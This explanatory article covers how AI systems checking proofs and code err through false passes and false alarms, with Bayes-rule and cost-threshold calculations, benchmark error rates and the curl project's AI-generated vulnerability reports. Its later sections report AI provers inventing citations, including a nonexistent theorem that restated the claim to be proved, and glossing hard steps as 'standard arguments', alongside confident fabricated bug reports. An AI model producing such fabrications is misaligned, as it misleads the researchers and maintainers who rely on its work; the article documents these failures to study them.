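# False passes and false alarms when AI assistants check proofs and code

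## What an AI checker does and the two ways it errs

People now ask AI assistants to check finished work as well as solve problems. Suppose a user gives an assistant a ten-step proof and a 200-line program and asks whether each is right. Step seven of the proof divides both sides of an equation by x − y, but nothing earlier rules out x = y. The program correctly counts the working days between two dates. The assistant should flag step seven and approve the program. It can err by approving the proof, which is a false pass (accepting faulty work), or by reporting a bug that the program doesn't have, which is a false alarm.

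A checker is whatever judges the work, and a generator is the model or person that produced it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes verification as the slow step, because AI systems can write papers much faster than referees can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. A day later it withdrew three because of a single sign error, which broke one paper's argument and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

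### Four kinds of checker

A language model reads the proof or program as text, reasons about it in words and gives a verdict, often with a list of supposed faults. It can accept work that no other automatic checker can, such as a proof in ordinary English, but nothing guarantees that its verdict is right. Liu describes an early draft of a number theory proof in which three AI systems found no error in twelve rounds of review. OSVerify, a checker that Liu helped build, then found one.

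Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They show what the program does, but only on those inputs. If a version of the working-day program gave wrong results for ranges that include 29 February, it would still pass twenty tests with dates in March.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. A person or model first writes the definitions, the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them. Lean would reject step seven, which cancels x − y, unless the proof showed that x − y is not zero. In August 2026 OpenAI's model produced a Lean certificate for each of the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Such a certificate establishes only the formal statement, which may not match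 what its author meant.

A person can check any of this, though slowly, and knows what a field takes for granted. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had expert mathematicians grade 39 AI-written proofs of research problems. Two or three referees graded each proof on a four-grade scale from essentially flawless to rejected.

Approvals from different kinds of checker are not interchangeable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes this point about the public records of AI work on the Erdős problems, where some entries are based on screening by a model, some on expert review and some on a kernel check.

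### Four outcomes, three rates

When a checker has to answer pass or reject, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker passes it | Checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is sound** | correct pass (1 − a of sound items) | false alarm (a of sound items) |
| **Work is faulty** | false pass (f of faulty items) | correct rejection (1 − f of faulty items) |

The false-pass rate f is the share of faulty items that the checker accepts. The false-alarm rate a is the share of sound items that it rejects. The base rate b is the share of submitted items that are sound, so it depends on the submissions and not on the checker.

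A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false passes from false alarms. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, the paper that introduced OSVerify, that sound solutions to hard research problems are rare, so a checker that rejects everything can look accurate. If 5% of submissions are sound, this checker is right 95% of the time, but it is useless because its false-alarm rate is 100%, even though its false-pass rate is zero.

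The table also depends on a line between sound and faulty work, and in practice someone has to decide where to draw it, because most long proofs contain slips. When the referees in the First Proof exercise were unsure how serious an error was, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions, which counted as a passing grade. Nie and colleagues separate minor errors from substantial ones that invalidate a solution, and they add that the place of the line depends on the task, since a slip that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in production software. Moving the line changes both f and a even if the checker stays the same, so two published rates are comparable only if their authors drew the line in about the same place.

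### "False positive" means opposite things in different papers

In research on AI checkers, "false positive" can mean opposite errors. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested AI checkers on 21 proofs and uses the term for a valid proof that the checker rejects. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether programs met their requirements and use it for buggy code that the model accepts.

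Both usages are reasonable. Sun treats the checker like a medical test, where a positive result means it found something wrong, while Jin and Chen treat "this is correct" as the positive answer. The two usages do not divide neatly between mathematics and code. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking proofs, counts over-strict marking as a false negative, in line with Jin and Chen. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also concerns proofs but uses the terms as Sun does.

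| Work | Its name for a false pass | Its name for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | false negative | false positive |
| *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* | false negative, type-1 error | false positive, type-2 error |
| Jin and Chen | false positive | false negative |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | false positive | false negative |
| Nie and colleagues | false positive | false negative |

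Nie and colleagues mostly report a "true negative rate", the share of invalid solutions that the checker rejects, which is 1 − f. With any paper, it is safest to check which items the rate divides by. The share of faulty items that the checker passes is f, whatever the paper calls it, and the share of sound items that it rejects is a.

### How far to trust a pass

Someone holding a piece of work that has just passed wants to know how likely it is to be sound. Neither f nor a answers that alone. Of everything submitted, a share b is sound, and 1 − a of that share passes, so sound passes make up b(1 − a) of the total. Faulty passes make up (1 − b)f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the two together:

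p = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)f]

Here p is the probability that the passed item is sound. Across a batch, the same fraction is the share of passed items that are sound, called the precision of passes.

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 items and errs one time in ten in each direction, so f and a are both 0.1.

| Base rate b | Sound items passed | Faulty items passed | Passed items that are sound | Rejected items that are faulty |
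|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 810 | 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

The checker is the same in every row, but the share of sound items changes. When nine items in ten are sound, an item that passes is almost certainly sound, but a rejection is right only about half the time. When one in ten is sound, a rejection is almost certainly right, but only about half the items that pass are sound. When one in a hundred is sound, most items that pass are wrong.

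The same rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that an item is sound divided by the chance that it is faulty. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a pass multiplies these odds by (1 − a)/f. For the checker in the table, this factor is 9, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds and odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. False passes weaken the evidence from a pass more than false alarms do. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 raises the factor only to 9.5, while halving the false-pass rate raises it to 18.

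Applying a false-pass rate measured on one generator's work to another's assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss a fault whoever produced it. This assumption often fails. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models and found that strong problem-solvers, when used as checkers, were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. The measured rate may therefore be too low for the second generator.

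Lu and colleagues define a checker's "verifier gain" as the precision of its passes minus the generator's own accuracy. This approximates the improvement from drawing new answers until one passes. For the checker in the table, the gain is 40 percentage points when a tenth of the answers are sound and about 9 points when nine-tenths are. Checking can therefore help most on hard problems, even though a pass is least reliable there.

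Designers choose the base rates of their test sets. Jin and Chen pair one correct program with one buggy program for every task, which fixes b at one half. In the three sets of proofs that Nie and colleagues use, 46%, 37% and about 19% of the proofs are sound. A precision of passes measured on any of these sets will mislead a reader whose own proofs or programs have a different mix. The rates f and a carry over better if the work is similar, and the reader can combine them with a different b.

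Outside test sets, b can be very low. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems and checks them with a language model. In one configuration the checker passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. This good result requires a very low f, because so few of the candidates were sound. But 17 is a small sample, and a checker whose passes were sound only 84% of the time would still get 17 out of 17 about once in twenty tries. The result also doesn't establish the value of a, since any number of the 197 rejected candidates might have been sound.

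Nie and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the reading load on experts. If p is the probability that a passed item is sound, someone must review 1/p passed items for each sound one found. For the checker in the table, this number is 2 at a base rate of 0.1 and 12 at a base rate of 0.01.

### One flaw is enough to reject

Accepting a proof also logically requires more than rejecting one, regardless of error rates. According to *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, a rejection needs one real and fatal fault, while an acceptance needs every precondition, case, imported result and link to the conclusion to hold. The user can reject the ten-step proof by noticing that x could equal y in step seven, but to accept it, they must establish that all ten steps hold and together prove the stated claim.

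Much the same is true of programs. A wrong count for one pair of dates proves the program faulty, but correct counts for twenty pairs don't show that it is right for all the others. However, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when the number of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them does prove the program correct. There are about 1.3 billion pairs of dates within one century, and a computer can test them all if something else supplies the right answers for comparison.

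A checker that finds no errors has therefore shown little. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using an AI checker to attack claims in economic theory, treats surviving such an attack as evidence, not proof, because a mistaken lemma would go undetected if both the generator and the checker accepted it. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results and found no confirmed error in a main result. They still label one of the ten "verification incomplete" because one reviewer found some of its analytic steps too compressed to check.

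A yes-or-no verdict can't show that a check was left unfinished, so designers have to decide how to count unfinished checks. Sun's checker marks each step of a proof as verified, flawed or open, and accepts the proof only if every step ends up verified. To mark a step flawed, it must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then confirm it. It also rejects the proof if five rounds in a row bring no progress on the open steps. A rejection can therefore mean either that the checker found an error or that it could not finish, and an author should respond to these quite differently.

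The asymmetry also makes false alarms more likely as proofs and programs get longer. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently from step to step, and rejects the whole proof or program if it objects to any step. It will reject about 10% of sound ten-step proofs. If it treats each line of a program as a step, it will reject about 87% of sound 200-line programs.

Only a real flaw justifies rejecting a proof, so somebody has to check the flaws an AI checker reports. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed 26 of the errors, so the precision of alarms, the share of reported flaws that are real, was about 90%. The judge had faulted the other three proofs for omitting a case that a fuller published proof includes but the statement did not require. Sun's checker rejected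 a sound proof because it did not assume that a certain group was linear, as specialists in that field do.

Sienicki and Sienicki report an odder false alarm, caused by an error in extracting text from a PDF. An early audit of one of the OpenAI proofs objected that a condition was reversed. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over one symbol made the formula give the probability of failure. The extraction software had dropped the bar, so the auditors saw a formula for the probability of success. Their objection was plausible for that formula, and they withdrew it once they looked at the original.

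A real flaw invalidates the argument that contains it, but not necessarily the conclusion. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that the company's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions still held after revision.

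## What each kind of error costs

Once a checker has reported, Bayes' rule gives p, the probability that the item is sound. Whether a p of 0.9 is high enough to accept the item depends on how much harm would come from accepting a flawed item or rejecting a sound one.

### The acceptance threshold

Write C_pass for the cost of one false pass and C_alarm for the cost of one false alarm. Accepting an item is a mistake only if the item is faulty, which has probability 1 − p, so accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_pass. Rejecting it is a mistake only if it is sound, so rejecting has an expected cost of p·C_alarm. Accepting costs no more than rejecting when (1 − p)C_pass ≤ p·C_alarm, which rearranges to

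p ≥ C_pass / (C_pass + C_alarm)

Suppose a mathematician wants to use a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a larger one, in a draft paper. If they accept the lemma and it is false, finding the fault later and redoing the work will take 50 hours. If they reject it and it is sound, they will spend 5 hours looking for a fault that isn't there. Accepting the lemma loses less time on average if p, the probability that it is sound, is above the threshold of 50/55, or about 0.91. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is 2.5 hours from accepting and 4.75 hours from rejecting.

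The threshold for the same lemma is different at other stages. While the mathematician is still sketching ideas, a false lemma might waste only two hours, because nothing depends on it yet. Just before other people start to build on it, a mistake might waste 500 hours.

| Stage | C_pass (hours) | C_alarm (hours) | Accept if p is at least | Decision at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching ideas | 2 | 5 | 0.29 | accept |
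| Drafting the paper | 50 | 5 | 0.91 | accept |
| Just before others build on it | 500 | 5 | 0.99 | reject |

Rejecting the lemma in the last row means not relying on it yet, not necessarily discarding it. The mathematician could also run a stronger check.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, which helps because few people can put a figure on either. The rule is to accept an item when the odds that it is sound are at least C_pass/C_alarm, here 10 to 1. The checker in the earlier example errs one time in ten in each direction, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and a rejection divides them by 9. The mathematician should therefore accept an item that passes only if at least 53% of the submitted work was sound to begin with. If more than 98.9% was sound, the mathematician should accept even what the checker rejects. Below 53% or above 98.9%, the verdict can't change the decision, and running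 the checker is worthwhile only for the particular faults it might point to.

The rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the part of machine learning that deals with sorting items when mistakes have unequal costs. Charles Elkan gave the general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), where correct decisions can also have costs. In that form, C_pass is the cost of accepting a faulty item minus the cost of rejecting it, and C_alarm is the cost of rejecting a sound item minus the cost of accepting it.

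The rule can be too lenient when applied to one item at a time. If a theorem rests on ten lemmas, each with an independent 0.91 chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 0.39. To raise that chance to 0.91, each lemma needs about a 0.99 chance of being sound. The harm counted for accepting an unsound lemma therefore has to include the harm to every result that depends on it.

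### How a false pass spreads

Part of C_pass is the work of finding and repairing the fault. The rest comes from people relying on the item before the fault is found. Papers may cite the lemma, programs may call the faulty function, and a bug may expose users' data. This second part is usually harder to estimate, because nobody knows at acceptance who will build on the item or how long the fault will stay hidden.

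OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 is a small, well-documented case. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and the company posted them in a public GitHub repository. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI sorted them into 372 families, each of which can contain several proofs of one result or several consequences of it. An error in one manuscript can therefore invalidate others in its family.

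A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Two of the three depended on a construction that the error invalidated, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify hypotheses and dependencies. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the error's spread did not surprise him and that more errors would probably turn up.

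Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The false pass did little harm because the correction came before many people could have used the results. The same sign error would have done far more harm if it had been found after a year of follow-up work.

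At the time, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Infobae reported that Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced those first. OpenAI had called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain faults. That warning lowers C_pass only for readers who wait until a result has been checked before building on it. The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden, because releasing early saved OpenAI time on checking, while a false pass mostly harms outside mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which was formally verified.

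OpenAI set a stricter standard later that month for a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. That makes sense for a Millennium Prize problem, where a false pass would be very public and many people would immediately start building on the result. But keeping the proof private also prevents anyone outside the committee from looking for faults in it.

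### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm takes the time of whoever has to refute it, often an expert. It can also lead an author to abandon a sound argument or change a correct program. And it makes people less willing to read the next alarm, which may be real.

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations, and a small team handles its security reports. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were what its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls AI slop, meaning confident accounts of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Only about 5% of the year's reports described a genuine vulnerability. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Some team members had about three hours a week for curl. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and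 240 person-hours reading reports for every genuine vulnerability.

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Its bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities between 2019 and July 2025, and Stenberg had worried that ending it would drive away skilled researchers along with the time-wasters. The false alarms may therefore have led curl to lose some genuine reports.

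The invented reports then largely disappeared. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as before the AI reports began, and the rate of reports at about twice that of 2025. By October every report involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. The payments ended around the time the models improved, so it is hard to tell which contributed more to the improvement in reports.

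curl's trouble now is mostly with reports of real but minor flaws. In November 2026 OSS-Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent the project 45 at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the others were not bugs at all, and the last had the matter backwards: the change it recommended would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

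The precision of alarms in this batch is therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for flaws of any kind. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but labelled things as vulnerabilities far too readily, though the project had also recently tightened its criteria for what counts as one. Even the accurate reports took work. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing an issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A plausible sequence of unusual options takes longer to refute than a made-up function name. When OSS-Scanner sent another 25 findings in the first week of December, the team postponed all of them until after its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026.

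Other organisations put findings aside without settling whether they are real. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery in which nearly half of the security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees closed or downgraded findings that they had not fully verified. The teams said they lacked time. This is limited evidence that false alarms destroy trust, since a team can also run out of time on true alarms. Either way, some real flaws stay in place after a checker has found them.

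### When a review comment is worth making

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put these costs into a formula for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to a program. They want it to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the reported flaw is real, and C_saved is the cost avoided by catching it. C_human verification is the cost of checking the comment, which the developer bears whether or not the comment is right. C_false alarm is the further damage a wrong comment causes.

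A comment is worth making when this total is above zero, which happens when

P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

If checking took no time, this rule would be the same as the acceptance rule, but stated in terms of the chance of a fault instead of the chance of soundness. Because checking does take time, the chance of a fault must be higher before a reviewer should comment, and even a correct review comment can be worthless. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. If fixing the typo saves less time than it takes to read about it, the reviewer should not mention it, even when certain it is there.

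Suppose a bug would lead to 20 hours of extra work if it shipped, a comment takes one hour to check, and a wrong comment wastes two more hours. The reviewer should comment whenever a flaw is more than 14% likely to be real, so most of its comments could be wrong and still be worth making. The formula alone is therefore not a reason for a reviewer to comment rarely.

The effect of false alarms on trust favours a high bar. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because people find them impractical and bypass them, so they prioritised few false alarms over full coverage and accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer real bugs. In the formula, this means a large C_false alarm. If each wrong comment does 20 hours' worth of damage because developers stop reading the correct ones, the bar in the example rises from 14% to just over 50%.

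A reviewer that flags more faulty changes can still stop fewer of them if developers ignore some of its alarms. Suppose one reviewer flags 90% of faulty changes, but developers check only half of its alarms, without regard to which are real. Together, the reviewer and developers stop 45% of the faulty changes. If a second reviewer flags only 70% but developers check every alarm, they stop 70%. The false-pass rates are 10% and 30% for the reviewers alone, and 55% and 30% with the developers included.

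Trębacz and colleagues do not measure how quickly trust falls as false alarms rise, so we don't know from their work whether developers really ignore half the alarms of a noisy reviewer. They call their balance an "opinionated guess". They report that developers change their code after about half of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that people are reading them, but this does not show how developers would respond to a noisier reviewer.

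For checks that run while a model is being trained to write code, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority, which is to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate more false alarms. No developer reads these alarms, so false ones don't waste anyone's attention or erode trust. A false alarm withholds reward from one good piece of code among many, while a false pass rewards faulty code and so trains the model to write more like it. The training check can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

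False alarms in training still do harm. If a check consistently penalises some kinds of sound code, the model will learn to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may become overly cautious or stylised in ways that frustrate users. They built two separate checkers partly for this reason, since a single one would risk failing at both jobs.

### Work where one missed fault is disastrous

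The more harm a missed fault could do, the weaker the case for a reviewer that rarely comments. Suppose C_saved is 100,000 hours, for a fault that could disable a hospital system or expose millions of people's data, and the other figures stay the same, including the 20 hours for lost trust. A comment is then worth making even if it has only a 1 in 4,800 chance of being right. A reviewer that reports only what it is fairly sure of would leave out nearly all the suspicions worth investigating.

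With the same costs, accepting such work is justified only if the odds that it is sound are at least about 4,800 to 1. If nine in ten submissions are sound, a pass from the checker that errs one time in ten raises the odds to only 81 to 1. Adjusting that checker to raise fewer alarms would increase its false passes and lower the odds further.

The argument from trust can also be answered here. Developers can ignore a comment on an ordinary change, but an organisation that runs dangerous systems can require a named person to resolve every alarm before release and pay for the time this takes. If someone reads every alarm, the loud reviewer in the earlier example lets through 10% of faulty changes and the quiet one lets through 30%.

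This works only if people have enough time to do it. curl is about as sensitive as ordinary software gets, and Stenberg (2026) insists in *ignore the slop* that the project can't ignore reports just because AI wrote them, since that would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. One report in autumn 2026 revealed a flaw serious enough for the team to bring a release forward by a few weeks, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. But the same team was close to exhaustion, and telling it to read everything with equal care would not have given it more people to do the reading.

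The curl project's solution was to sort reports by how much harm a miss would do. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team could quickly rate over 90% of the submissions from the last few years below high severity. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, which the team accepts because those flaws do limited harm.

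This kind of sorting depends on the severity labels, and Stenberg finds that both AI systems and human reporters judge severity poorly. Overstating a flaw's severity wastes some of the private team's time. Understating it is worse because it exposes a dangerous flaw to the public before there is a fix. Stenberg considers that risk low because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

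A team can also vary the reviewer's strictness across its code. Developers using Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer can instruct it, for a whole repository or a single package, to report anything from only the most certain and critical faults to as many findings as possible. A team can then request many findings for the code that handles payments, with someone assigned to respond to them, and few for a research notebook.

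## How often models misjudge proofs

Calculating p requires values for f and a. Since late 2025, several groups have measured one or both on proofs that experts had already judged. Most papers report the share of sound proofs that a checker passes and the share of faulty proofs that it rejects, so each error rate is 100% minus the reported figure. The newest models in these tests are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both from before August 2026. The exact rates are therefore dated, but the kinds of mistake have been similar across tests.

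### Olympiad proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step as faulty if it contained an error, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier faulty step. A solution counted as sound only if every step was sound, and by this standard 42 solutions were sound and 158 were faulty.

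Pandit and colleagues then ran 29 models as checkers. The table gives the error rates of six of them, first for single steps and then for whole solutions.

| Checker | Faulty steps passed | Sound steps rejected | Faulty solutions passed (f) | Sound solutions rejected (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
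| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% | 84% | 2% |

GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the faulty steps but only 6% of the faulty solutions. Most faulty solutions contain several faulty steps, and a checker only has to object to one of them to reject the whole solution. False alarms also accumulate across steps, rising from 6% of sound steps to 14% of sound solutions.

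A checker can also reject a faulty solution without finding the fault. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the first faulty step, it named the right one in only 63% of the faulty solutions.

The weaker checkers marked nearly every step correct. Llama 3.3 70B passed 173 of the 200 solutions, and 24% of those were sound, barely more than the 21% in the whole set. GPT-5 passed 46, and 36 of those (78%) were sound. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong checker among openly available models, accepted a step that equated the coefficients of two polynomials after showing only that the polynomials agree at one point. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, still passed 78% of the faulty steps, although it had been among the best on an older benchmark with easier problems.

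*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025), a study by a team mostly at NVIDIA, reports a small test on harder material. GPT-5 checked 48 proof attempts that GPT-OSS, a weaker OpenAI model, had written for two difficult problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Every attempt contained a critical error, but GPT-5 passed 7 of them. Neither showing GPT-5 a correct proof for comparison nor taking the majority of five verdicts eliminated the false passes.

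Seven out of 48 is about 15%, but with so few proofs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. The uncertainty is wider than that range because all the proofs concern the same two problems. The test cannot be used to estimate a because it included no sound proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B on 429 competition proofs and took the majority of five verdicts on each. The majority verdict was right 89% of the time. Their figures imply that it passed about 8% of the faulty proofs and rejected 21% of the sound ones. Nearly four-fifths of the proofs were faulty, so most of the correct verdicts were rejections.

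A checker could even score well on a set of proofs without judging the reasoning, by picking up clues that have nothing to do with mathematics. On another set of competition proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that marks a proof right only if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. The rule scored 65%, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often got geometry wrong, and the models that were best at proving used hyphens to separate sections.

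### Advanced and research-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* tests checkers on 888 AI-written proofs, from undergraduate mathematics up to the exams that doctoral students must pass. Most of the proofs were chosen because a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts on them. Experts with doctoral-level training then labeled a proof as faulty if it had a fatal error, which invalidates the argument, and as valid if it had at most slips that a small correction would fix. The last column of the table gives the share of faulty proofs that a checker rejected with an explanation matching the experts' analysis.

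| Checker | Faulty proofs passed (f) | Sound proofs rejected (a) | Faulty proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27% | 21% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 33% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 35% |

GPT-5.5's worse results here can't be fairly compared with GPT-5's on the olympiad solutions because the tests are too different. The selection here removed proofs that are easy to judge, which raises both error rates. In the olympiad test, an early mistake also makes every step that relies on it faulty, so a checker has several chances to object.

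Comparisons within the table are safer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 erred in opposite directions, so the same verdict is stronger evidence from one than from the other. A pass from GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by about 3, while a pass from Claude Opus 4.8 multiplies them by about 1.6. A rejection from GPT-5.5 divides the odds by about 3.5, while one from Claude Opus 4.8 divides them by more than 10. Someone who wants a few reliable objections to look into might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.8, even though it passed most of the faulty proofs.

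Skill at writing proofs was a poor predictor of skill at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at proving the undergraduate problems. On 31 doctoral-level problems used in both the writing and the checking tests, the better provers tended to reject more of the faulty proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but also more of the sound ones. GPT-5.5 wrote the most correct proofs for these problems and rejected about 47% of the sound proofs it checked, more than twice its rate on the full set.

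GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors. A person who knows the field could dismiss many of these objections quickly, so the false alarms may be less of a burden than one would expect from their rate.

In June 2026, Sun tested checkers on 21 proofs from the first round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research mathematics problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. Sun ran each checker three times and counted a rejection as correct only if the checker also located a real fault.

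GPT-5.4 passed an average of 2.3 of the 10 invalid proofs and rejected 2.7 of the 11 valid ones when given an ordinary request to judge the whole proof. A version for coding agents, instructed to be strict, passed 2 and rejected 3.7. The same version passed 1 and rejected 2 when it received the proof one sentence at a time. Sun's checker, which must justify every step in writing, passed none and rejected 3.

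The last two checkers both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, but they made different errors. Sun's checker is the better choice if false passes do serious harm, though it raised one more false alarm. It passed none of the ten invalid proofs, but this is weak evidence that f is near zero, because a checker that passes a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject ten in a row about once in 18 tries.

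Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. This may be weak evidence of its ability to check a new proof, because the First Proof material had been public for months and Sun suspects that Google's training data included it.

### Where the missed faults are

Of the 112 faulty proofs that GPT-5.5 passed in *AdvancedMathBench*, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument or a false claim. Another 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Structural faults can be hard to see because every sentence in an incomplete proof may be true. To notice a missing case, the checker has to work out which cases are needed and compare them with the ones the proof covers.

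The second round of First Proof had human referees and no AI checkers, but the referees' reports describe the faults a checker would have to catch. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the AI systems often handled the routine parts of an argument in great detail and hurried over the hardest step. In some proofs, the systems said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". In others, they cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

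In one extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a problem in metric geometry. It cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, then deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contained no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove. The deduction was valid, so a checker that accepted the citation would have found no error.

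Other false citations are harder to spot. In a proof about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but claimed it holds at every starting point, when it holds only at almost every one. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. To catch it, a checker has to find the cited source and compare its exact conditions with the proof. Systems that tried to check their own citations still made many citation mistakes.

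Sun saw the same weakness in the checkers. The invalid proofs that GPT-5.4 accepted contained false claims about a specialised subject within a careful, orderly argument. All three simpler checkers accepted one such proof, written by the AI system Aletheia, in every run.

Unfamiliarity with a field also causes false alarms, as with the group that Sun's checker did not assume to be linear. The same checker rejected two proofs that are valid by experts' standards. Both divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the checker objected because the stated conditions allow those entries to be zero. Specialists assume the entries are positive for the matrices normally used in such problems.

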